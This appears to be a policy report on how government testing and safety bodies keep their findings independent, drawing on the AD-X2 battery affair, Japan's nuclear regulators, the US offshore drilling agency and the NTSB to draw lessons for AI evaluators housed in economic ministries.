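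Astin hoped to settle the matter with a test that followed Ritchie's procedure. In May 1952 the Bureau obtained old batteries from a naval depot. Ritchie approved 16 of them, and a commercial battery shop rewired these into 32 six-volt batteries. The test began on 3 June. Astin used a table of random numbers to choose which half to treat. He and one helper from outside the battery laboratory added the powder, and only Astin knew which batteries had received it. The staff charged all the batteries for about four days. They then discharged some and opened others so that nine judges, including Ritchie, could compare the plates.

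| What the Bureau compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Total energy delivered | No statistically significant difference |
| Energy delivered at 300 amperes, roughly what a starter motor needs | Untreated batteries gave 6 to 7 watt-hours more |
| Condition of the plates | The judges found no significant difference |

The Bureau also measured the density of the acid, which rises as a battery charges. Two of the three charging lines held ten pairs of batteries, five treated and five untreated, and the density rose more in the untreated pairs. The statisticians tested whether chance could explain this by counting the ways to choose five pairs out of ten. Only seven of the 252 possible choices give a total rise at least as large as the untreated group's. If the powder did nothing, random assignment would favour the untreated group this strongly only 2.8% of the time. Anyone with the ten measurements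 can repeat the count by hand.

Ritchie rejected the result, saying the Bureau had changed the procedure in ten places. The main dispute was over when to dilute the acid. The powder itself made the acid denser, so Ritchie's limit might have led the staff to dilute only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit a few days before the test, but nobody had written it down.

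### The rival test at MIT

Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate's small business committee, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an independent test. Harold Weber, a chemical engineer there, reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells in December 1952. The committee announced the results in a press release with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie had hired as a consultant. Laidler wrote that the tests gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer".

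The MIT report did not go that far. James Beattie, another member of Weber's team, had written that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use, but the press release left this out. Physics Today's *The Astin Case* reported the Bureau's explanation that most of the MIT tests drew only 5 to 10 amperes, while starting an engine takes 200 to 300. The MIT team had also used very dilute acid. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight differences, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles, and an ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect. MIT had tested whether the powder had any effect, but the committee's staff presented the results as evidence that it was worth buying.

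### Weeks removes the director

The Post Office relied on the Bureau's tests when it ordered Ritchie's mail stopped as fraudulent on 24 February 1953. Within three days the postmaster general suspended the order at Weeks's request. On 4 March Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the Bureau, barred it from giving the public any information about battery additives. A Commerce official told the Bureau to burn its copies of Circular 504 but settled for having them locked away. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case it disappeared. On 24 March Sheaffer asked Astin to resign.

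Weeks explained himself to the small business committee a week later. He accused the Bureau of lacking objectivity and complained that its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". He also told the senators that part of his department's job was "to help business in every possible manner". He was a director of a company that had used AD-X2 on an expensive battery and been pleased with the result.

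Weeks had a second complaint, which later accounts tend to omit. He accused the Bureau's scientists of discussing forthcoming reports with people who might want the additive off the market. In effect, he was alleging that the Bureau had been captured, to the benefit of established battery makers. The files gave this charge some support. The head of the battery section had asked the National Better Business Bureau whether it wanted a new circular, and had hinted that the Bureau of Standards might test AD-X2 if the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, took an interest. Nothing suggests that these contacts changed a measurement, but they made it easier to portray the laboratory as an ally of big companies against a small one.

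Weeks was also right that the Bureau had more power than its legal position implied. The Post Office called it a "Supreme Court" on such questions, he said, and an unfavorable test could lead the Post Office to cut off a company's mail. Astin told the senators that the Bureau only found facts and left regulation to others. An AI evaluator whose results inform export controls or government purchasing would be in much the same position.

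### How Astin kept the job

The news broke on 31 March in a column that about 300 newspapers carried. Three days later Bureau employees found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, as History Today's *AD-X2* recounts. Physicists' organisations protested to Weeks. As many as 400 Bureau staff threatened to resign, and the head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that losing people in one area alone would set back the guided missile programme.

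Weeks needed the scientists' help as well. He had promised the Senate an inquiry into the Bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine the battery tests. Detlev Bronk, the Academy's president, refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, and said his differences with Astin had nothing to do with scientific conclusions.

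In June Astin testified for about eight hours before the small business committee. Most of the other witnesses favoured AD-X2, and the chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking how so many hard-headed businessmen could be fools. Weber told the senators that nobody could draw a definite conclusion about the powder's commercial value from the MIT experiments, but the committee still considered the question open. Weeks announced on 21 August that Astin would remain as director.

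The Academy's committee reported on 30 October. Its ten members, none from the Bureau, called the quality of the battery testing excellent and found the data adequate to support the view that AD-X2 was without merit. The report settled the matter for scientists, but it came ten weeks after Astin was reinstated. Martin (2025), a historian of science, argues that Astin won more because scientists organised than because the evidence was strong, and the dates fit that argument. Astin's manner also helped. Thye, who never accepted the tests, said he would like to have Astin as a friend.

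### What the Bureau gave up

Ritchie benefited from the affair for some years. The postmaster general cancelled the fraud order in August 1953, citing the conflicting testimony. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case, and after 103 sessions its examiner ruled that users' testimony offset the laboratory evidence. The commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. In 1960 it ordered Ritchie to stop advertising AD-X2 as government-approved.

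The ban on distributing Circular 504 was apparently never lifted. The Bureau's detailed report of April 1953, which included the blind test, carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it. The approval for public release now printed on it is dated October 2015.

A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, examined all the Bureau's work. It thought weapons research had grown too large, and in September 1953 four divisions with 2,000 people moved to the army and navy. It also recommended that outside scientists review each part of the Bureau every year. To keep the director out of politics, it recommended that he and the secretary divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. The Bureau eventually gave up such testing, while the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office remained responsible for judging sellers' claims. The laboratory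 therefore secured its independence partly by giving up the work that had provoked the attack, which a body that exists to test companies' products cannot do.

Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*, notes that Weeks strongly supported the Bureau for the rest of his time in office. The Bureau stayed in the Commerce Department, although the physicist Gaylord Harnwell had argued in June 1953 that it should become an independent agency if being there exposed it to commercial pressure. A law protecting the director from dismissal would have stopped Weeks but not Ritchie's campaign in the Senate, which began before Weeks took office and produced the misleading account of the MIT tests.

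### The same dispute over a confidential AI model

Weeks could dismiss the director and lock up the publications, but he could not change the results other people got. The battery powder, AD-X2, was on sale, and MIT and several military laboratories tested it themselves. Outsiders can also test an AI model whose weights are public. They can check a published method too, as cryptographers did when they found a weakness in a NIST encryption standard. They cannot repeat a test of a closed model before its release, and the released version may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

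An AI evaluator would have an easier case to make than the Bureau did in one respect. The Bureau had to defend the claim that AD-X2 did nothing, and Ritchie could always ask for another test. A minister courting AI companies would be more likely to resent an alarming result than a reassuring one, so the evaluator would more likely have to defend an alarming one. That is easier to prove, provided that somebody outside the ministry can see the demonstration.

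Outside review could work even when tests are secret. The Academy's committee needed the Bureau's data and staff, but it could have done its work without making either public. A similar panel of scientists with security clearances could examine secret AI tests, though this would probably require the developers' consent or a law. Appointing the panel before any dispute would be safer, because Weeks accepted a review on the scientists' terms only when he was already in trouble.

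The public protest in Astin's defense would be harder to repeat for the head of an AI evaluator. Scientists and journalists could defend Astin because they knew which finding had angered the department. If a minister dismissed the head of an AI evaluator over a classified result, the public might not learn the reason. Nobody has identified a disputed test behind the removal of Collin Burns from the US center in 2026, and Burns did not get the job back.

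Threats to resign would also carry less weight coming from AI testers. The Bureau's staff included people the missile programme could not easily replace. AI testers are scarce too, but a minister who disliked their work might be glad to see them go, and many would probably join the companies they had been testing. The physicists who protested in 1953 had no stake in battery additives, whereas a large share of today's experts on frontier models work for the developers.

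The Bureau's precautions against bias would work just as well in secret. An evaluator can hide from its graders which company's model produced each answer. It can also agree on the procedure in writing before the test, including the details that Astin and Ritchie left to conversation. It could then file the procedure and the raw results with an outside body before its minister sees the conclusions, a more orderly version of what the Bureau's photographer did. Reviewers could then tell whether anyone had altered the findings, if someone had the authority to order a review.

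## Safety regulators split from economic departments in Japan and the United States

The Bureau of Standards stayed in the Commerce Department after 1953, but after some later disasters governments separated safety work from the promotion of an industry. Japan took nuclear regulation out of its economy ministry in 2012. The United States divided offshore drilling safety from leasing and revenue collection in 2010 and 2011, but kept all three in the Interior Department. Critics of housing AI evaluators in economic ministries rely heavily on these two cases. In both, the regulators could give companies orders, and the government announced the split before the main investigations had finished.

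### NISA inside the economy ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw nuclear plants from 2001 to 2012. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), attached to the energy agency that promoted nuclear power. Government and business had both embraced nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s as a way to secure Japan's energy supply.

Officials moved between promoting reactors and overseeing their safety, because METI gives its generalists a new post every two or three years. NISA's head in March 2011, Nobuaki Terasaka, had studied economics and came from a post in charge of retail and distribution policy. METI chose his successor that August from the same post. An official whose strictness with the utilities upset colleagues' plans could soon be working beside those colleagues. Short postings also left little time to learn reactor engineering,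 which the companies' engineers had practised for decades.

NISA sometimes directly helped promote nuclear power. In 2011, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to have local people raise favourable questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel in one of its reactors.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires Japan to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not require the two to be in different ministries, and members enforce it only by reviewing one another's reports. Japan's government thought an agency within METI was separate enough, and a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely agreed in 2007. The team found NISA effectively independent of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could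 make this clearer.

### The warnings about tsunamis and power loss

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant's main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the tsunami that followed reached about 14 metres, flooding the emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

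TEPCO and NISA had known of the tsunami danger for years. In 2002 a government earthquake panel said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave might reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for further study, and NISA received the figure only on 7 March 2011. The geologist Yukinobu Okamura had already pointed out at one of NISA's own expert panels in 2009 that an enormous tsunami struck the same coast in 869, but NISA did not order new defences.

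Parliament later appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist, to investigate. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk. NISA also let TEPCO decide when to reinforce the plant to meet new earthquake guidelines. By the day of the accident, TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three reactors that melted down.

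METI shared responsibility for the rules on power loss with the Nuclear Safety Commission, an expert panel in the Cabinet Office that was supposed to double-check the ministry's work. According to NAIIC, the panel told the operators that they need not plan for a long blackout because one was so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. The panel, which had fewer powers than NISA, deferred to the companies even though it was part of the centre of government, where Britain's AI evaluator now is.

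### What the parliamentary commission concluded

The commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. It called the accident "manmade" and attributed it to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO regulatory capture. The regulators habitually asked operators what they wanted before making new rules, which could have interrupted the plants' operation and weakened TEPCO's position in lawsuits.

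The commission wrote that NISA's place in METI made the problem worse, but it found the root causes in the whole system of organisation and regulation. In the foreword, Kurokawa also blamed habits of obedience and insularity in Japanese culture, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. If so, moving NISA to another ministry would have achieved little.

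Neither the culture nor the ministry fully explains the Fukushima Daiichi accident, because other plants had the same regulator, NISA. Onagawa, owned by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the epicentre, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. It survived largely because the company had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, far above the waves its engineers expected. Under NISA, a plant's safety depended heavily on its owner's caution. NISA's link to METI helps explain why nobody forced a less cautious owner to act.

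### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Parliament passed the law creating a new regulator on 20 June 2012, about two weeks before Kurokawa's commission reported. According to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*, Kurokawa had complained that the cabinet was deciding before the investigation was over. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September and replaced both NISA and the Cabinet Office panel. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but the minister cannot direct its decisions. Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* notes that the reform also restricted moves from the NRA to jobs at METI or in the nuclear industry.

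The NRA has used its powers in ways NISA never did. Its 2013 rules required operators to prepare for severe accidents, which had been voluntary, and applied to existing reactors as well as future ones. It broadcasts its commissioners' meetings. An IAEA team praised its independence and openness in 2016. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

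These gains were slow and expensive. Japan had no working reactor from September 2013 to August 2015, and only 14 of its 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. Hokkaido Electric applied in July 2013 to restart a reactor at Tomari and waited 12 years for approval. METI estimated that replacing nuclear power cost Japan an extra 3.6 trillion yen in fuel in the 2013 financial year alone.

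Most of the delay in restarting reactors had causes other than the regulator's separation from METI. The new rules were stricter, courts and local governments stopped some restarts, and several operators struggled to show that the faults beneath their plants were inactive. A regulator inside METI that applied the same rules honestly would also have been slow, though its minister would have been under heavy pressure to speed it up.

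Separating Japan's nuclear regulator from the economy ministry could not create new experts. Most of the first staff of the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) came from its predecessor, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, since few other people in Japan knew how to regulate a reactor. The NRA absorbed a separate organisation of nuclear engineers in 2014, but in 2016 an IAEA team still advised it to improve its technical skills and inspections.

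Recent criticism concerns whether the NRA's separation from METI is weakening. By 2022 former METI officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat. That summer its staff met METI officials several times, without telling the commissioners, to discuss letting reactors run longer. A 2023 law then moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the NRA's legislation to an electricity law that METI administers. The commissioners approved the change four to one. The majority argued that how long the country uses a reactor is a question of energy policy, and the NRA still has to judge whether an old reactor is safe.

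The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group, objects to the NRA's use of staff on loan from companies. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) found people from regulated firms and their subcontractors working in the licensing departments. The rules bar them from handling their own employer's business. The group concedes that they are a fairly small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees, but their number has grown considerably since 2012.

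Another complaint is that strict rules can breed complacency. A private ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident called Japan's approach "homework style", because operators aim to meet each requirement and then consider themselves safe. The requirements cover only events that somebody has anticipated, and moving the regulator to another ministry does not change that.

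### Oil revenue and drilling safety in one agency

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed safety on the rigs. It belonged to the Interior Department, which had orders to expand energy production, though it is not a commerce ministry. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the agency's three "conflicting missions" had to be divided. A new office took over revenue collection in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later.

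The usual explanation for the agency's failure starts with financial incentives. Federal revenue rose with production, which strict regulation can slow, and Congress let the agency keep part of its rental income for its own budget. The department's inspector general also reported that employees who collected royalties in the form of oil had accepted meals, trips and parties from companies, and that staff at an inspection office in Louisiana had gone hunting and fishing with offshore operators. A co-chairman of the president's commission on the spill described the agency as "overly susceptible to industry influence, certainly outgunned and possibly captured".

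In *Structured to Fail?*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2017, Carrigan (2012) doubts that collecting revenue made the agency neglect safety. Carrigan grants that the agency may have been a poor regulator, but argues that its revenue and safety staff barely worked together. In 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators were in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado, while more than half of its accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana. The offshore staff did not even pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed to check royalties, which would be odd if the offshore staff had been preoccupied with revenue.

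Revenue collection was also the part of the agency that Congress complained about. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue and seven mainly about offshore energy. These complaints weaken the claim that the agency sacrificed safety for revenue, because an agency that did so would be expected to collect revenue well.

The rental income is weaker evidence of a conflict than it first appears. Congress fixed the amount the agency could keep. The money came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving more wells would, if anything, have reduced it.

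Carrigan's budget figures can also support the other side. From 1983 to 1997, the offshore group's funding fell by 38% after inflation, and the part for regulation fell by 24%. Over the same period, the revenue group's staff grew from 466 to 691 as Congress tried to fix that group's failings. A separate safety agency would not have shared a budget with the revenue group. The theory of mission conflict predicts this kind of harm, which comes more from a shortage of money at the top than from carelessness among inspectors. The figures don't prove that the shared budget caused the cuts, because the offshore group lost about two dollars for each extra dollar the revenue group received, and a simple transfer would explain only one of them.

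Leasing and safety were much closer together, since the same offshore group decided where companies could drill and checked how they did it. Carrigan accepts that conflict was possible there, but he attributes the agency's cooperative style largely to presidents, members of Congress and a public who wanted more domestic oil. Politicians could have put the same pressure on a separate safety bureau. Inspectors would also have kept their friendships with people in the industry after a split. One employee in Louisiana told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

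Separation had also failed before. Until 1982, one Interior bureau ran offshore leasing and another supervised the leases and collected royalties. A congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars", and the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year in royalties. The department created MMS to solve these problems. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau that followed MMS had restructured without fixing long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement.

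### The offshore bureaus merge again

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that reunites the leasing and safety bureaus and leaves revenue collection in its separate office. According to the order, the split duplicated management and computer systems and made coordination harder. Many of the two bureaus' offices were already in the same cities. The order keeps the drilling rules written after 2010 and presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda.

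According to the order, reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the way MMS was organised. The order leaves out a recommendation from those reviews. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that both the department's own reviews and the president's commission called for separating safety enforcement from lease sales. Democrats in Congress have asked for an audit of the merger, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, says the administration also wants to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%.

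The new arrangement fits poorly with the evidence about MMS. The department has kept revenue separate from safety, although their staff had little contact even when they shared an agency. It has reunited leasing with safety, where a conflict was more likely. But leasing and safety are also the functions that most need to work together, because the people who approve a well and those who inspect it use much of the same information. The order includes no comparison of accidents or inspections before and after the split, so we can't tell from it whether separation made drilling safer.

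Even a separation made by law can be challenged later. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) describes how executive orders and other developments have since challenged the resulting regulator's independence.

After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's legal duties but did not move the agency. The lawmakers who negotiated the text said they wanted to address public perceptions and did not expect the agency's organisation or functions to change.

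### A comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters draw attention to agencies that failed, and many others combine missions without making the news. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores from a White House scheme that graded almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of the grade that measured whether a program had met its goals, for 1,062 programs, and averaged these scores within each agency, giving better-funded programs more weight.

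| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and runs other programs | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators and 15% lower than the agencies that did not regulate. (A Cato Institute review of the book gives these gaps as 32% and 17%, which are how much higher the other two groups scored than the mixed agencies.) After controlling for funding and either political leaning or parent department, the mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points lower than all the others. If mixing made no difference, a gap as large as the raw one would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

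Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and other programs 48.2. If officials were neglecting regulation in favour of an easier or more popular task, the regulatory programs should have scored lower. The nearly equal scores fit Tirole's "grasp all, lose all" better than Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which officials drop one task to concentrate on another. Staff in mixed agencies were also slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap.

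The scores have serious limits as evidence about safety. White House budget officials, with the agencies' involvement, awarded them for meeting stated goals, and an agency can meet modest goals for years before a disaster. Agencies with a conservative reputation did better under a Republican president. The data also compare different agencies at one time and do not follow any agency through a split. Governments may combine functions where the work is hard to coordinate, and such work might go badly under any structure. The table therefore does not show that dividing a mixed agency would raise its score by nine points.

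It is also unclear which of Carrigan's categories an AI evaluator fits, because it does not regulate. Carrigan found no drop in scores for agencies that combined research with other kinds of programs, which is probably the closest match for a testing unit inside NIST. But agencies that combined services delivered by federal employees with other programs scored 11 points lower, and testing a company's model could count as such a service.

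Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) again found that agencies with more programs did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. When an agency had to both support and restrain them, its staff became less sure of its priorities. Whether an agency's missions conflict seems to matter more than how many it has. The study is therefore more relevant than the earlier comparison to a ministry that both courts AI developers and examines their models.

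The White House scores also partly support the case for independent agencies. Programs run by independent commissions averaged 74 on the full score, compared with 66 in ordinary departments. Research programs were among those with the clearest advantage, though there were only 11 such research programs. Outside the commissions, limits on the president's power to choose and dismiss an agency's leaders made no measurable difference to scores, so having several people in charge may have helped more than legal protection did.

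### What carries over to a body that only tests

Japan put its AI evaluator under METI in February 2024, less than 12 years after it took nuclear safety away from the same ministry. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because the AI institute cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. NISA, METI's former nuclear regulator, could hold up a reactor worth billions of dollars, so the utilities and their allies in the ministry had a strong reason to keep it weak. There is also no treaty that requires governments to separate AI testing from AI promotion.

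Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the US Minerals Management Service failed mostly by not using their enforcement powers. AI evaluators have no such powers, so an economic ministry cannot make them lax about enforcement. But the pressure on evaluators grows once other officials act on their results, because a bad finding can then harm a developer nearly as much as a regulator's order.

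The benefits of leaving are smaller too. The NRA could risk angering the utilities because their reactors could not run without its permission, and it kept some of them waiting for more than a decade. An AI evaluator that left without gaining a right of access would have no such power over developers.

Japan's limits on staff rotation would be easier to copy because they would not need a new agency. A ministry could bar the head of its AI evaluator from moving to or from a post that involves attracting AI investment. This would also favour people who stay long enough to learn the work.

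NISA knew from 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. It could have ordered TEPCO to act or told the public, but it did neither. An AI evaluator that finds a comparable danger can't order the developer to act. It can only warn the developer and ministers in private or tell the public. If its parent ministry can keep the finding secret, the evaluator has no other way to make a reluctant company act. The Japanese public learned how much NISA had known only after the reactors melted down, largely because parliament gave a commission the authority to demand documents.

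## Two ways to protect published findings, through separation or publication rules

A government that wants a testing body's findings to reach the public can separate the body from its parent department, or leave it there and limit how the department can interfere with its publications. The United States has done both. Congress made accident investigators a separate agency in 1974, but left the main economic statisticians in the Commerce and Labor departments under strict release rules. Neither group writes rules for industry, so both resemble AI evaluators more closely than Japan's nuclear regulator does.

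### An accident board inside the Transportation Department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 with five members and a small staff to find the probable causes of accidents. Congress wanted it to be independent but placed it in the new Transportation Department for "housekeeping", because a large department could handle personnel and budgets more cheaply for a body with fewer than 300 employees. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. FAA mistakes can contribute to crashes, so the board sometimes had to blame an agency that shared its headquarters building.

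According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), the FAA's two most senior officials asked the board in October 1970 to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. They disliked an unreleased report that gave the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 midair collision in which more than 80 people died. The board refused. The committee thought the request had seemed reasonable to the officials because the FAA and the board shared a department and a building.

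White House aides then pressed the board's chairman, John Reed, to remove its executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat whose work Reed praised. A former aide to a Republican senator took over nearly the same job under the title of general manager. He had no background in aviation safety, but he told the investigators that the board was not independent, and he tried and failed to change its definition of "probable cause".

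The committee considered the worst episode to be one in the spring of 1973, when the board was deciding whether to repeat in its annual report a passage from an earlier edition about its doubtful independence. A Transportation Department official told Reed that Republican members might be "disciplined" if they supported doing so. In their letters to the committee, the members gave different accounts of the details. William Haley remembered Reed also passing on a request to avoid public criticism of the FAA, while Isabel Burgess wrote that Reed had not used the word "discipline" with her. Reed said the official later called back and told him to ignore the threat.

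None of the letters describes a changed accident report, so the case for separation depended heavily on appearances. The board had made that argument itself in the passage that caused the trouble. It was convinced the department had not infringed its independence, but wrote that the appearance of dependence was "nearly as detrimental as would be actual infringement", because it made people doubt the board's objectivity. An evaluator has the same problem when outsiders suspect it of hiding bad results, because its silence does not reassure them.

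Congress made the board a separate agency in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the lawmakers' reasoning that no agency could do such work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. According to a White House file on the bill in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the act also required the board to send its budget and legislative proposals to Congress at the same time as to the administration. Congress can therefore see the board's original requests before anyone cuts them. An evaluator inside a ministry normally has no such channel, and its minister can cut its requests in private.

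### Results without orders

The board cannot make anyone follow its advice. It mainly issues safety recommendations to whichever agency, manufacturer or operator could fix the problem. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing. The Senate's bill allowed 60 days, while the law now allows 90 and requires reasons for a refusal. Companies have no such duty, but the board tracks their responses too and publishes its verdict on each one. Journalists and bereaved families can quote an official's refusal after the next crash.

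In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent. Its *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 closed that year after acceptable action and nine after unacceptable action, so the action was acceptable for 88% of these. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the acceptance rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008.

These percentages make the board look somewhat more successful than it is. They leave out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. The 2025 figures also count a recommendation once for every recipient whose case the board closed, so they are not strictly comparable with the older ones. The board itself decides what counts as acceptable, and NTSB's *Status Definitions* notes that it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. A high rate shows that recipients usually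 did roughly what the board asked, which is impressive given that it can't enforce its recommendations, but the rate doesn't measure how many lives this saved.

The FAA has been less receptive. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations to the agency and found that nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. In January 2026 the board finished investigating a collision near Washington between an army helicopter and an airliner, which had killed 67 people a year earlier, and made 50 recommendations. Six months later the board's chairwoman was still pressing for action on the open ones (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

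A technology or commerce department could accept the same duty to answer its AI evaluator without any reorganisation. The duty would probably have less effect at first, because the accident board can point to wreckage and deaths, while an evaluator testing an unreleased model usually has to warn about harm that has not happened yet. The duty would also achieve little if the evaluator's advice stayed secret, since outsiders could not judge the department's answer.

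### Company experts without company conclusions

The people who best understand an aircraft are often the ones who built it, so accident investigators face a problem similar to that of AI evaluators. The board deals with this by making the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others "parties" to an investigation. Their engineers help to examine wreckage, read data and establish facts. The parties may propose findings to the board, but they do not take part in its analysis or decide the probable cause. The board does not let lawyers or insurers represent a party.

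The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports concern about this arrangement because the board relies heavily on experts whose employers have an interest in the outcome. Some specialists wanted the board to work more closely with government laboratories and universities instead. A company that helps collect the facts can influence which facts investigators look for, even if it never sees the draft conclusion.

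The board has some ways to discipline the parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot driving system, after Tesla released information about the crash during the inquiry. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a door panel that blew out of a 737 in flight, because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters. The board could do this without losing access to evidence because it has subpoena power. An AI evaluator that expelled a developer from a voluntary test would usually lose access to the model as well.

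Companies also have less to fear from the board's conclusions because federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawmakers could offer AI developers the same protection in exchange for earlier access. They would have to decide whether this was fair to people harmed by a model, who would have to prove their case without the best available account of what went wrong.

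An evaluator in any department could copy the division of labour now. A developer's engineers could help set up the model, explain odd results and correct factual errors, then leave before the testers decide what the results mean. The evaluator could publish any disagreement alongside its report. However, this arrangement would not stop the minister from interfering with the conclusion.

### Dismissals from the board

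Separation was supposed to keep politicians from influencing the board's conclusions, and Congress supported it with rules about members. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. The 1974 act allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice-chairman and a Democrat, in a one-sentence email that gave no reason. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warner (2025) asked President Trump to reinstate Brown unless the administration could show that the removal was lawful. Brown sued, and Democracy Forward argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2025) that the board held no substantial executive power because it could neither write nor enforce safety regulations.

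The law then changed on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Brown's case failed on 31 October. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge held that under the new ruling the board's members exercised executive power, so Congress could not protect them from being fired by the president.

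The White House had already removed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. According to Funk (2026), in *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*, it alleged that he had drunk on the job and harassed staff, which he denied. The board had more than 1,000 investigations open at the time. In August another member, Michael Graham, announced his retirement without explaining its timing. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, calculated that his departure would leave three members in October, the legal minimum for doing business, unless a new member arrived first. The staff had also shrunk, from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 in September 2025, which NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* attributes to departures and a government hiring freeze.

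The board's legal independence is clearly weaker than it was in 2024, but its work doesn't show this yet. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before, and bluntly criticized the government's part in the Washington collision, finding that the design of the airspace there posed an "intolerable risk". Nobody has produced evidence that either dismissal was a punishment for a finding. But members now know that the president can remove them at will, and outsiders couldn't tell if one of them softened a report's wording as a result.

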